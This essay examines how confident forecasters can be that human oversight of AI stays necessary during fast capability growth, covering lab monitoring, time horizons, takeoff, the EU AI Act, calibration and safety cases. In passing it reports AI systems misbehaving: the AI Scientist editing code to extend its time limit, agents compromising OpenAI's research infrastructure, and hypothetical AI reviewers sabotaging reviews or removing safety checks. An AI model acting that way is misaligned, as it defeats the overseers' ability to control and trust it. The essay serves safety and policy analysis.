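# How confident forecasters can be that human oversight of AI stays necessary during rapid capability growth

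## Oversight, rapid capability growth and long research tasks

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, directly or through tools they control. Overseeing a chatbot can be as simple as reading its answer before acting on it. AI agents, which are programs built around large language models, need more oversight. An agent takes a goal in plain words, makes a plan and carries it out by running code, editing files and calling other software, sometimes for hours. AI companies now use agents for part of the research that leads to their next models, and some forecasters expect agents to take on research projects of weeks or months within a few years. The question is how confident forecasters can be that people will still need to oversee such systems by then.

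Human oversight takes time and money. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how far AI already speeds up AI development, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, described human code review as a new bottleneck in its own work. Competing companies have reason to shorten or drop whatever slows them down. The question matters in practice because dropping oversight that is still needed is dangerous, while keeping unneeded oversight wastes effort.

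### What oversight consists of in an AI laboratory

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI research as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Someone who can stop an agent but doesn't understand what it is doing meets neither condition. Passi and Singh reach a similar view in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They argue that a pause button helps only users who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. Both support distinguishing effective oversight, which catches and corrects a substantial share of serious errors, from oversight that exists only on paper.

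Human oversight in an AI laboratory has five parts. People set the task, including what the agent may access or change and what counts as success. They watch the run, review the result, and decide whether to release it, either by using a new training method in the next model or by offering a model to customers. They also need to be able to stop the work at any point.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives these stages some content. The research problem was whether a weak AI model can train a stronger one, which stands in for a future in which people, as the weaker party, must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Success had a single measure, the "performance gap recovered". The floor is the weak teacher's own score. The ceiling is the score that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. The measure gives the share of the distance between them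 that the strong model covers when it has only the weak teacher to learn from:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

With invented numbers, if the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70, the result is 0.5.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. According to the technology news site The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then received a work environment each, a shared forum, access to a server that scored their attempts, and a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on what they found, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the project.

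The agents put in 800 hours of work within five days, or nearly eighteen hours a day each, and anyone following them live would have had nine streams to read. Nobody could follow every agent live at the scale of a whole company. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. This still counts as human oversight as long as people control the monitoring software, but in a looser sense than most readers would expect.

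An older case that Passi and Singh retell shows more clearly why oversight is needed at all. In 2024 Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, and put a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. A person who saw only the finished result could easily have missed this.

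The next step is review, which looks easy in this project because people had fixed the measure beforehand and the result was a number. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap on the weak-to-strong problem in seven days, while the agents recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000. But the test used models much smaller than those Anthropic sells, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the larger size. The score was correct but a poor guide to the method's value, and anyone deciding on release by the score alone would have thought the method was ready for use. Anthropic describes direction-setting as the only meaningful role that a person played in the project. That is a fair description of the run, but it leaves out whether the score meant anything outside the test, which is the part of review that matters most for the next stage.

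OpenAI provides the better example of stopping. On 20 July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that hosts its training runs. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows how partial such a stop can be. In August the company placed extra restrictions on its new Astra model. Computing power for experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59 percent the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI could quickly halt work on a particular model, but slowing its research as a whole would have required a different kind of decision.

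### Time horizons and long research tasks

The length of an agent's assignments affects every one of these stages. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, produces the best-known series. According to figures Anthropic cites, Claude Opus 3 could manage software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours. The horizon has lately doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR could determine only that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

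The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task in one hour. Horizons are usually given at a 50 percent success rate, which means the model fails half the tasks of that length. Success rates are higher on shorter tasks. The most advanced model that Chan and colleagues could cite in March 2026 reached 80 percent success on tasks that take a human an hour and ten minutes.

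From here on, a long research task means work that would take a skilled researcher weeks to months, counting a month as 160 working hours. Starting from twelve hours, it takes a little under two doublings to reach a 40-hour working week and a little under four to reach a month. It is unclear whether doublings on software tasks carry over to research.

Plenty of hard, impressive work takes less time than this. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test of longer work. A team led from Princeton gave agents the main research questions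 of two unpublished papers, which the papers' authors had spent months on. The authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. In research of this kind, it is seldom obvious when the work has succeeded. A researcher may follow a promising idea for some time, find that it leads nowhere, and have to go back and choose another.

The weak-to-strong project falls between these cases. Its 800 hours would make five working months, but they are agent hours and do not count towards a time horizon. It was probably still a long task in human time, since two people had closed less than a quarter of the gap in a week. But the agents could get a score for each attempt, and no such score was available for the work in the two unpublished papers. Two tasks of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to supervise.

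### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

AI research differs from other tasks that agents might do for weeks on end because its product is better agents. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help more. The idea goes back at least to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, gives a modest present-day example. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself. If the models trained in them turn out better at making such environments, that would complete one cycle of recursive self-improvement.

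Companies define "recursive self-improvement" more or less strictly, which causes confusion. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. By OpenAI's definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way. The usage here is closer to OpenAI's, and "full" recursive self-improvement means the version without people.

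A takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities grow much faster than before, mainly because AI does AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 and co-written by researchers from several laboratories and universities, describes years of progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Software can run in many copies at once, so automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and each improved generation would enlarge that workforce again. If the two years between the four-minute horizon and the twelve-hour one had been compressed into two months, reviewers would have had two months instead of two years to learn how each new generation of agents goes wrong.

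Researchers disagree about whether this will happen. Experiments need computing power, which is harder to multiply than software, and when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest part tends to limit the overall pace. The workshop participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and the other a slower rise that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Workshop participants did agree that the answer matters for oversight because people understand less of the research as AI does more of it, and have less time to notice a problem and act as the research speeds up.

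As of late 2026, AI development still depends on people, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have a research process that runs without them. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. By August it "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, which means it could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Anthropic found no area of that work in which Claude operated fully autonomously. OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and that humans remain central to AI development. These are the companies' own measurements, and a company could cite them to appear either advanced or careful.

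### The question and the spread of answers

How long that will remain so is a separate question from whether it should, and published answers often conflate the two. Passi and Singh take the firmest position, that human oversight of AI agents will always be necessary. They argue that an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step by misreading what the user wanted, losing track of context or mishandling a tool. They expect better agents to fail less often but never to stop failing. That is easy to accept, but their conclusion also assumes that people would catch enough of the remaining failures to be worth keeping in place. Passi and Singh themselves observe that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent, which makes this assumption harder to support.

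The opposite view is that better alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, will make oversight obsolete. One future Anthropic describes comes close to this. In it, models are aligned enough and good enough at research to find safety solutions that people have not found, and wise enough to halt development if they cannot. Anthropic presents this only as a possibility, alongside another in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound from one generation of models to the next until people lose control. Even if AI builds its own successors, Anthropic expects people to shift most of their effort to oversight and verification.

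Other views fall between these extremes. OpenAI stated in September that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, foresees "a whole research lab in a data center" but would still want people in charge and setting the goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. That would keep people in the first of the five stages, but he says little about who would monitor the run or review the result. A forecast that oversight will be needed also does not imply that it will happen. GovAI worries that people may have little or no oversight of automated AI research just when losing control would be hardest to reverse.

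Chan and colleagues distinguish how much oversight the research needs, how much people are able to provide, and how much they actually provide. The need would fall if AI systems made fewer errors than people, and rise with the volume of work and the stakes of each decision. People may be able to provide more oversight because agents leave detailed logs and can help with checking, but researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Much of the disagreement about the future of oversight is about which of these effects will be stronger. When Chan and colleagues proposed ways to measure them in March 2026, they found little data on how often human reviewers miss errors made by AI.

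## What it means for oversight to be necessary

The claim that AI systems will still need human oversight in some future year can mean three things. People may be needed for success, because agents left alone would get stuck or do the work badly. They may be needed for safety, because agents left alone would finish the work but do more damage. Or they may be needed for accountability, because a law requires a person or someone has to answer for the result, however well the system performs. Evidence for one often has little bearing on the others, but a forecaster with good grounds for one can easily become too confident of all three.

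### Success, safety and accountability

How much a field needs people to get its work done is a matter of degree. In a post on how to define powerful AI, the blog Planned Obsolescence measures it by how far output would fall if people stopped working in the field. Farm output would still fall by 100 percent, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. AI systems reach what the post calls adequacy once they can make any progress at all on their own. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow the field more than removing the people. At supremacy, the field would speed up without people, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a strong program. The post's author doubts that AI research has reached adequacy and thinks agents left entirely alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but would not be very surprised to learn that they had already reached it.

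Between adequacy and supremacy, the claim that people are needed is neither clearly true nor clearly false. The blog counts AI research as fully automated when a leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed, though it acknowledges that this figure is arbitrary. Such a company could carry on without people, but it might still want them if a rival was close behind.

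An agent that gets stuck needs people to succeed, but getting stuck does not make it dangerous. If it runs on an isolated computer and no law covers the work, leaving it alone wastes only computing time. The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose that agents have reached supremacy in AI research and design a new model with a flaw that none of their tests detects. People would slow the work down, but one of them might find the flaw. If the law does not cover research inside the company, safety is the only reason left to keep people involved. Progress towards supremacy weakens the case for people as contributors, but it does not weaken the safety argument in the same way, because more capable agents can also do more damage.

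Under the European Union's AI Act, oversight can be necessary for accountability alone. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on its output, reverse or disregard a result, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These measures should be proportionate to the risk. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with a possible exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule has no exemption for accurate systems, so two people would still have to check the results of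 a system that never misidentified anyone, even though neither the success nor the safety of the work depended on them.

Article 14 is weaker evidence about AI laboratories than it may seem. The Act does not cover research and development before a product's release, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page. It also excludes systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page). Whether it covers a model that a company uses only in-house is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Pistillo argues that it does, unless the company built and deployed the model for research alone. On that reading, the Act could cover an agent that helps with both experiments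 and personnel files, but would not cover one that only designs the next model. Even then, Article 14 would apply to a covered system only if it also counted as high-risk.

Political leaders have proposed a much broader principle. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He also warned the committee that AI development might soon have little or no human involvement.

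Burnham can hold both views because the principle is a norm and the warning is a forecast. A norm states what people ought to do, so if every AI company dropped human oversight in 2028, they would violate Burnham's principle without making it false. But a forecast that people would still be overseeing AI research that year would be wrong. In the principle, "always" means that no exceptions are allowed. A forecaster who used the word would be claiming to know about every system that anyone will ever build.

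Norms do affect forecasts indirectly, since oversight is more likely to continue if governments adopt the principle and enforce it. Whether they will is far from settled. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham also argued that elected governments should shape the future of AI, a reason for oversight that would apply even to a system everyone knew to be harmless.

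### Needed in fact and needed given the evidence

Oversight can be necessary for safety in two senses. It is necessary in fact if removing it would make outcomes worse, whether or not anyone knows this. It is necessary given the evidence if we don't yet know enough to justify removing it, even if removing it would turn out to be harmless.

The letter that Burnham cited, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, makes one claim about what will happen and another about the evidence. In the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believes, but is "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It is much firmer about the evidence, writing that there is "no reliable evidence" that current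 safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. One would expect this difference in confidence, because reading the existing studies is enough to establish that nobody has shown the techniques to be adequate, whereas predicting a loss of control means predicting how systems that do not exist yet will behave.

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. Call a system harmless if removing human oversight of it would not make outcomes worse. Oversight then stops being needed given the evidence only if the system is harmless and someone has also shown it to be:

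P(needed given the evidence) = 1 − P(harmless) × P(shown to be harmless, if it is)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future system has a 60 percent chance of being harmless, and that if it is harmless, there is a 10 percent chance someone will have shown this by the date in question. The probability that oversight is in fact needed is 40 percent, but the probability that the evidence available on that date will call for oversight is 94 percent, because there is only a 6 percent chance that the system is harmless and has been shown to be. A forecaster who thinks the system is probably harmless can therefore still be very confident that nobody should leave it unsupervised yet.

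How confident forecasters can be that oversight will stay necessary depends on the standard of proof for removing it. Someone who demands proof that a system will never make a serious error can be certain that oversight will always be needed, whatever AI systems turn out to be like. A useful forecast has to name a standard that a harmless system could meet. One candidate is an independent body's acceptance of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Under a standard like this, confidence that oversight is necessary can fall quickly, since a single sound demonstration that a system meets the standard would end it for that system.

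People who argue for oversight often move from the claim that we have good reason to keep it now to the claim that it is in fact needed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object to the view that better alignment will make oversight obsolete, because it relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. That is a good reason to keep oversight now, but it does not show that the advances will never come. They add, as Passi and Singh do, that failure is a normal part of acting in a human world. This is a claim that oversight is in fact needed, and it requires much more support than the claim that the advances have not been demonstrated.

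### When oversight is worth its cost

Even when a system is dangerous, a particular form of oversight may do no good. Four quantities are enough for a rough test. Let p be the chance that a task contains a serious error, q the share of such errors that people would catch in time, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of the oversight. Oversight is worth keeping when

p × q × L > c

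In an invented example, a task has a 2 percent chance of a serious error, an error that gets through costs $5 million, and oversight costs $20,000. Whether the oversight is worth its cost depends on how good the overseers are at catching errors.

| | People catch 50 percent | People catch 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without oversight | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss that oversight prevents | $50,000 | $10,000 |
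| Cost of oversight | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Net benefit | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Expected loss that remains | $50,000 | $90,000 |

If people catch only a tenth of the errors, the company would save money by ending the oversight, but the system is exactly as dangerous as it was in the other column. A manager would be seriously mistaken to conclude that oversight has become unnecessary because the system is safe. The present form of oversight catches too few errors to be worth its cost. The company could look for a form that catches more (oversight breaks even at 20 percent), restrict what the agent can reach so that errors cost less, or not run the task at all.

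The table also helps to distinguish whether oversight is needed from whether it is effective, sufficient or actually exercised. Its effectiveness depends on q. Its sufficiency depends on the bottom row, and a remaining loss of $50,000 per task may be too much even if the oversight is well worth its price. Whether it is exercised depends on what reviewers do in practice. If they catch half the errors in the tasks they check but check only one task in five, they catch a tenth of the errors overall, however good the written policy is. Legal definitions do not settle these points. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. These correspond to p and L, not q, so a system can be high-risk in law even if the people assigned to oversee it catch nothing.

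The test is limited because it assumes that an error people catch causes no loss, and that people are as likely to catch errors that would cause large losses as those that would cause small ones. If reviewers find the spelling mistakes and miss the sabotage, q has to be the share of the loss they prevent, which will be much lower than the share of errors they catch. The test also doesn't suit a loss that nobody could recover from, such as losing control of AI development, because it relies on an average and no one can put a believable dollar figure on such a loss. For ordinary research errors, though, a company could estimate all four numbers, and it probably knows least about q.

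### Four hard cases

An AI reviewer may find more faults than any person, but the need for human review depends on how many faults a person would find after the AI has finished. If the AI reviewer in the example above catches 80 percent of serious errors, the chance that one remains falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. A person who still catches half of the remaining errors prevents an average loss of $10,000 at a cost of $20,000, so human review is no longer worth paying for, even though the person is as good at it as before.

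That result assumes that people must look at everything. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found an arrangement that needs less human checking. Their AI checker judged 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human checkers. When the researchers used the human verdicts for just the 280 sentences on which the AI was least sure, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent. Checking a sentence is far easier than checking a month of research, so the figures may not carry over, but the study does show that people can improve the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are on average. Jain and colleagues also point out that an AI reviewer might sabotage its own reviews. In that case people would be needed to oversee the reviewer even if they had nothing to add to its reviews.

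If a person approves everything, the agent may be making no serious errors, or the person may have stopped reading. The record of approvals looks the same either way. Mitchell and colleagues call the second case approval fatigue, and they suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the person catches. If the person misses 18 out of 20, q is about 10 percent, provided that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Without such a check, a perfect approval record is not evidence that oversight works or that it has become unnecessary.

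Naming this person as responsible may still let an organisation meet the need for accountability in form, even if it does nothing for safety. Passi and Singh warn that overseers without real control become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. It would be hard to show that such an arrangement breaks the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight, and a legal paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, notes that the duty to make people aware of over-reliance is difficult to enforce.

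The same problem arises with people who set the goals but read no code. There is a good argument that they will be needed for a long time. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of what people want, and that AI systems are unlikely to work this out in completely new situations without asking. But knowing what they want doesn't help goal-setters notice that an agent has quietly removed a safety check. To catch such errors, they also need tests they can trust or reports from reviewers who do read the code. A forecast that "people will still be in charge" may therefore come true in a company where nobody can see what the agents are doing. That company could even be fully automated as Planned Obsolescence defines it, because the blog's thought experiment removes only the technical staff.

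The last case is a harmless system that nobody can show to be harmless. In the example with reviewers who catch half of the errors, oversight pays for itself unless the chance of a serious error is below 0.8 percent. To be 95 percent confident of that from the error count alone, a company would need about 373 tasks in a row without a serious error. If each task is a month of skilled work, that is about 31 years of work, though agents might finish it in weeks. The count is useful evidence only if people would have noticed an error and if later tasks are like the earlier ones. At $20,000 a task, the company would spend about $7.5 million on oversight that prevented nothing, but the spending would be justified given what the company knew.

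### Questions that can be resolved

A vague forecast about oversight can be right under one reading and wrong under another, and the forecaster can choose the reading afterwards. To prevent this, a forecast needs a date, a class of tasks, a kind of need and a judge. The wordings below all use 31 December 2028. Pistillo notes that OpenAI hopes to have a true automated AI researcher at least nine months before then. The tasks are AI research projects that would take a skilled human at least a month, done inside the company that built the agents. A "yes" means that oversight is still needed in the sense that the wording specifies.

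| Kind of need | Question | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Success | In a trial of at least 50 such projects, did agents on their own complete at least 25 percent fewer than the same agents with human oversight? | Outside researchers who do not know which projects had oversight |
| Safety, in fact | In a contained trial of at least 400 such projects, did more serious errors get through without human oversight than with it, when the automated checks were the same? | An independent auditor with full access to the records |
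| Safety, given the evidence | Is there still no safety case for unsupervised work on such projects that an independent public body has accepted? | The AI Security Institute or an equivalent body |
| Accountability | Does European Union law require a person to oversee such projects? | The EU's Court of Justice or, if it has not ruled, the European Commission's published guidance |

The question about success replaces the blog's thought experiment because no company will fire its researchers to settle a forecast, but it tests single projects rather than the progress of a whole company. For the question about actual safety, the auditor would have to define a serious error before the trial. A separate forecast could cover the effectiveness of oversight, for example whether reviewers at a named company will catch at least half of the serious errors that an outside evaluator plants in such projects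 during 2028.

Finding people to judge these questions may be harder than wording them. According to Inc. Russia (2026), which summarises the AI Security Institute's letter, developers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it. The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring and on the transparency of automated research, which an outside judge could use. If nobody runs the trials, the questions about success and safety in fact will have no answer, and a careful forecaster would state separately how likely that is. The question about evidence still resolves to "yes" if nobody does anything, which makes it the easiest of the four to be confident about. However, a "yes" in 2028 could mean either that companies tried to make the case and failed or that none of them tried.

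## How a calibrated forecast differs from a guarantee

Suppose a forecaster gives 95 percent to the claim that no independent public body will have accepted a safety case for unsupervised month-long AI research projects by the end of 2028. She expects about one in twenty of the claims she makes with that confidence to fail. If a public body accepts such a case in 2027, that may be one of the failures she expected. A guarantee allows no failures, so the same event would show that she should not have given one. Passi and Singh's statement that people will always need to oversee AI agents is worded as a guarantee, but their evidence could at most support a forecast.

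### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about nine in ten of the things she calls 90 percent likely come true. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and can't be judged from a single one. If a claim she put at 90 percent turns out false, she may be overconfident, but a calibrated forecaster would also be wrong about roughly one in ten such claims.

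Short runs of success are also weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time will get 20 claims right in a row about one time in eight. If she claims 99 percent confidence each time, she needs 29 correct claims in a row before an observer can reject, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the hypothesis that she is right only 90 percent of the time. Probably no one has 29 resolved forecasts about the oversight of AI systems far more capable than today's, so a forecaster who claims to be calibrated on this subject is relying on her record with other questions.

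Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Scoring rules reward forecasters both for calibration and for telling the likely cases from the unlikely ones. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one of the two best-known rules in 1950. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. I. J. Good, who later wrote about the "intelligence explosion", proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

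Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better in both. Under either rule, a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should state exactly what she believes.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails to happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
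| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99 percent | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 90 to 99 percent improves the logarithmic score by about 0.095 if the event happens and worsens it by about 2.3 if it doesn't. The possible loss is 24 times the possible gain. With p as the true chance of the event, 99 percent is the better forecast only if

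p × ln(0.99 / 0.90) > (1 − p) × ln(0.10 / 0.01)

which works out at p above about 96 percent. The next step, from 99 to 99.9 percent, pays only if the true chance is above 99.6 percent. The Brier score is a little more forgiving and puts the first of these break-even points at 94.5 percent.

Someone who makes 100 claims, of which 93 come true, would average 0.26 on the logarithmic score, where lower is better, if she gave each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. She would average 0.33 if she gave each claim a 99 percent chance.

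Some forecasters dislike the logarithmic score because one wrong forecast made with 100 percent confidence ruins a lifetime's record. That penalty seems too harsh for ordinary questions, but less clearly so when the forecast is that a powerful AI system needs no supervision, since a company that acts on that forecast and is wrong may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### What a guarantee requires

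A guarantee needs a proof, or a proven bound, that covers every case in a stated class, and the assumptions behind the proof have to be true. Software engineers have produced a few guarantees of this kind. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's other software, behaves exactly as its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. They had to assume that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, worked correctly. A faulty chip could therefore make the kernel misbehave even if the proof had no mistakes.

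Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world, and a safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A proof that the probability of harm stays below some figure, even if not zero, would still be a guarantee, because the bound would hold in every case covered.

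An AI agent might spend a month designing a new training method for a company. One safety specification might be that the agent never weakens the company's monitoring software, and engineers could conceivably write a world model of the company's computers accurate enough to show which actions would do so. But the company also cares whether the model trained with the new method will deceive its users. Guaranteeing that it won't would require a mathematical definition of deception and a world model that predicts the behaviour of a neural network nobody has trained yet. It would therefore be much easier to prove that the agent acts safely during the project than to prove that the resulting model is safe, and recursive self-improvement could do the most damage through that model.

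Andrew Dickson objected more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that for most of the threats people worry about, nobody has a description of the physical world detailed and accurate enough for a proof to apply to the world itself. Supporters of the proposal can reply that a world model may allow for its own uncertainty by covering a range of outcomes, and that AI systems could do most of the work of finding proofs, because checking a finished proof is mechanical. Both replies have some force, but the second addresses the labour of finding proofs, and Dickson's main concern was whether their assumptions are true.

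In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for a more modest result than earlier work had sought, a limit on the probability that a particular action breaks a safety rule. Software would calculate this limit while the agent runs. It evaluates the action under many hypotheses about how the world works, gives weight to the plausible ones that predict the most harm, and blocks the action if the calculated risk is too high. The mathematics requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered. This is much easier to satisfy than knowing which hypothesis is true, but it is still an assumption about the world that no proof can establish.

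No developer has a guarantee of this kind for today's leading models. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that there is no known way to fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend, according to *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary from HeadTopics. Models could still act as intended nearly all the time. Even if the guaranteed-safe approach succeeded and people stopped watching the work, they would still have to decide what the specification should contain and whether the world model was accurate.

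### Where a safety case fits

A safety case is structured like a proof, with smaller claims supporting a main claim, but it ultimately rests on tests and judgements that could be wrong. For example, a company might claim that its agents can safely do month-long research projects without human review. It could argue that the agents cannot reach anything beyond their assigned computers, that monitoring software catches nearly every attempt to do so, that the agents behave in real work as they do in tests, and that the company can undo any remaining damage. If an auditor gives each of these claims a 95 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has only an 81 percent chance of holding. If part of it fails, the agents may still turn out to be harmless by luck.

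Safety cases are routine in several dangerous industries, but they have sometimes failed. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. That assumption made them less careful about the argument that was supposed to test it.

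OpenAI's proposals for regulating the AI industry now include something close to a safety case. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. This is better than a single approval because the company would have to make its case again for each stronger generation.

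How much confidence such a demonstration deserves would depend on who measures the limits and who judges the safeguards. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. InfoCom notes that outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. A model could therefore exceed a limit before the measurements showed it.

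### What testing can establish

A safety case usually depends on tests at some point, and the simplest evidence from tests is a count of failures. Suppose that each trial fails with probability r and that the trials are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for r:

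(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the statistical rule of three gives 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Clean month-long projects | Skilled human work they represent | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 years | up to 9.5 percent |
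| 300 | 25 years | up to 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 250 years | up to 0.1 percent |
| 30,000 | 2,500 years | up to 0.01 percent |

If the failure rate were 1 percent, a company that ran 10,000 projects a year without oversight would have about 100 serious failures a year. It could still have completed 300 earlier projects without one, a record that would impress most managers.

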